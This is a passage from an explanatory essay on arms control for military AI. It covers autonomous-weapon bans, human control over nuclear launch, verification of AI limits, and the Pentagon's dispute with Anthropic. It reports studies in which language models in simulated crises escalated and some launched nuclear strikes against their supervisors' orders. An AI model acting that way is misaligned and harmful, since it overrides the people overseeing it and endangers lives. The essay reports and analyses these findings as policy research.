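| AI that decides on a nuclear launch | Yes, for most | As far as anyone knows | Partly | Yes | No | Nuclear test pause since the 1990s, without the monitoring |
| Target-recommendation software | No | No | No | No | No | Aircraft between the world wars |

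A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would resemble the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, since armies could still use autonomy against equipment such as tanks, radars and other drones. This distinction is hard to draw because vehicles have people in them. The 1997 landmine treaty bans mines that a person sets off, but not mines designed for vehicles to set off. A rule on drones could likewise forbid software that treats the shape or heat of a human body as a target. Demand is a greater problem, because soldiers on foot are a main target for drones in Ukraine, whereas few commanders in 1995 had much need to blind anyone.

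Systems with unpredictable effects are easier to give up because commanders have little use for them, as Nixon's advisers concluded about biological weapons. But a ban on them would be hard to draft, because every weapon sometimes misses and governments would have to agree on how much unpredictability is too much. A more precise rule would forbid a weapon from changing its own targeting criteria after launch. Either rule would ban something few armies knowingly want, so its main value would be to make them test new systems properly before rushing them into war.

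Target-recommendation software meets none of the five conditions. Several armies use it daily, and much of it combines ordinary tools for sorting images and records. Inspectors could not examine it without learning what an army knows about its enemies. Governments failed to limit aircraft between the world wars for similar reasons, and had to rely on rules about bombing. Governments today could write rules for this software too, such as a minimum review of each target or a published error rate. But a vague requirement for "human judgement" would have the same weakness as the 1907 ban on bombing "undefended" towns, because an officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing a name could claim to have complied.

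### AI and nuclear launch decisions

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment appeared as a line in the accounts of their meeting, with no definitions or provisions for inspection. By early December 2026, neither government was known to have withdrawn it, but they had not made it a treaty.

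Wider agreement has been difficult. Hassan Elbahtimy notes in *10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference* that a recent UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command passed despite opposition from the United States, Britain, France and Russia. The three Western powers had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, so they probably objected to something other than the basic principle. Elbahtimy thought the subject might come up at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, according to NTI's *Three Strikes*.

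Most of the conditions hold for the rule. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and their leaders have little reason to let a machine decide whether to launch them. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s for that situation. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with Moscow was lost, a few officers in a bunker could order a launch. Accounts from people involved suggest that the designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

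Experiments with AI models give leaders another reason for caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. These were general-purpose models in a game, and current ones may behave differently, but a similar fault in a real command system could escalate a real crisis.

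The harder question is which tasks the rule covers. A president who has a few minutes to decide depends on what others report about radar and satellite data. If software interprets the data and drafts the options, a person still makes the decision but may have little basis for doubting the software. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces through AI-supported networks already includes nuclear command and communications. A rule limited to the final order would not restrict any of these uses.

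Outsiders cannot see whether a state is keeping a rule against automating nuclear launch decisions. Lamberth and Scharre use nuclear command as their example of a limit that rivals could not verify. But this matters less than it would for most weapons, because a state has little reason to copy a rival that automates its launch decisions. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating on biological weapons for the same reason. A state gives up almost nothing by keeping the rule, so even a small chance of preventing an accidental nuclear war makes the rule worthwhile.

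### Can anyone verify limits on military AI?

Inspectors have distinguished between weapons that look alike. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the similar-looking SS-25. Experts built a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted, Fujimoto and Benz recount. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements like this one, which any trained expert can check, and that AI has no equivalent yet. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do by studying its internal structure, but specialists do not yet accept the results as conclusive.

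Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting the features of weapons that inspectors can see, rather than the software. A treaty could ban all armed drones below a certain size, whether a person or software controls them. Such a ban would be much easier to check, but Russia and Ukraine now depend on small armed drones and would be unlikely to give them up just to prevent a later software update from making them autonomous. States could also regulate behaviour, for instance by setting how close an unmanned warship may come to other ships. Rivals can watch ships, at least in peacetime, though a government could quickly change how its ships behave.

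Engineers could also make the software harder to change by storing the code that requires human approval in a chip that nobody can rewrite, or they could attach a device that alerts inspectors to any change. Lamberth and Scharre warn that such an alert could be dangerous, because an army that installs a routine upgrade just before a war might appear to be breaking the treaty and so make its enemy more likely to attack.

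Logs would help investigators after an attack. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed that states record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack. The state would keep the record secret but give an international body a short digital fingerprint computed from it. Any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint. If someone questioned the attack, the state would hand over the record and the body could check it against the fingerprint. This would protect military secrets fairly well. But a state could fail to log an attack, and a record of someone pressing a button does not show that the person thought about the attack. Logs may be most useful to armies that want to know whether their own officers follow the rules.

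Checking computing hardware is a more promising way to monitor AI, though mostly for other kinds of systems. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which are hard to hide. Baker thinks mechanisms built into those chips could show whether a developer was following agreed rules on training, if engineers first find ways to check the chips without exposing private data. He recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, because the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. One of his example rules would require developers to use certain safety measures when they train large models for autonomous weapons.

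Drones mostly use small models, which need far less computing power than large ones. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing needed to train a program to classify images to a given standard halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a reduction of about 4,000 times. A drone uses much the same skill to find a tank. Running a trained model takes even less computing than training it. Checks on data centres might therefore cover the large models that help officers plan attacks or choose targets, but not the program on a drone.

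Politics could also be an obstacle. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One lesson comes from the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed to preserve the American lead. China could object to chip-based checks on the same grounds, because American companies dominate the supply of equipment for making advanced chips and the United States has restricted China's access to such chips since 2022.

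### When a supplier refuses

Private companies build the most capable AI models, so they can also try to delay a military use. Google did so in 2018, when it decided not to renew its contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven after thousands of employees protested. The Pentagon continued it with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, went much further. Anthropic allowed many military uses of Claude, but its contract terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic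 three days to accept similar terms, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March officials ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons was closer to deferral than renunciation. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the company's chief executive wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, but that the best current AI was not reliable enough for them. He said that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. The Pentagon maintained that it must be free to use software for any lawful purpose.

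American courts have reached different conclusions. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Her order blocked a designation under one law and a wider ban on government use, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse expected the full court to grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s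 Case Next?*, 2026).

Other suppliers filled the gap within months. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users now had models from OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Michael, who was not a neutral judge, said users preferred the new OpenAI models.

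According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the contract lets the military use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restricts little, because the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve every attack, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. OpenAI also provides its models only through data centres and does not install them on devices such as drones, which is a more practical limit. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a data centre, so it could not use the models in the situation where armies most want autonomy. This limit would not stop a model in a data centre from picking targets for weapons that are still connected.

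There is no public sign that Anthropic's refusal delayed any weapon. The dispute was about contract terms, not a particular weapon, and the Pentagon is not known to have planned to put Claude in one. The refusal made more people aware of the question, but it also showed other companies what refusing could cost, since Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business. Refusals would work better if every capable supplier joined in, but that is unlikely while they compete for the same contracts. The Pentagon has also made itself less vulnerable to a refusal. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model and said his priority was to have several.
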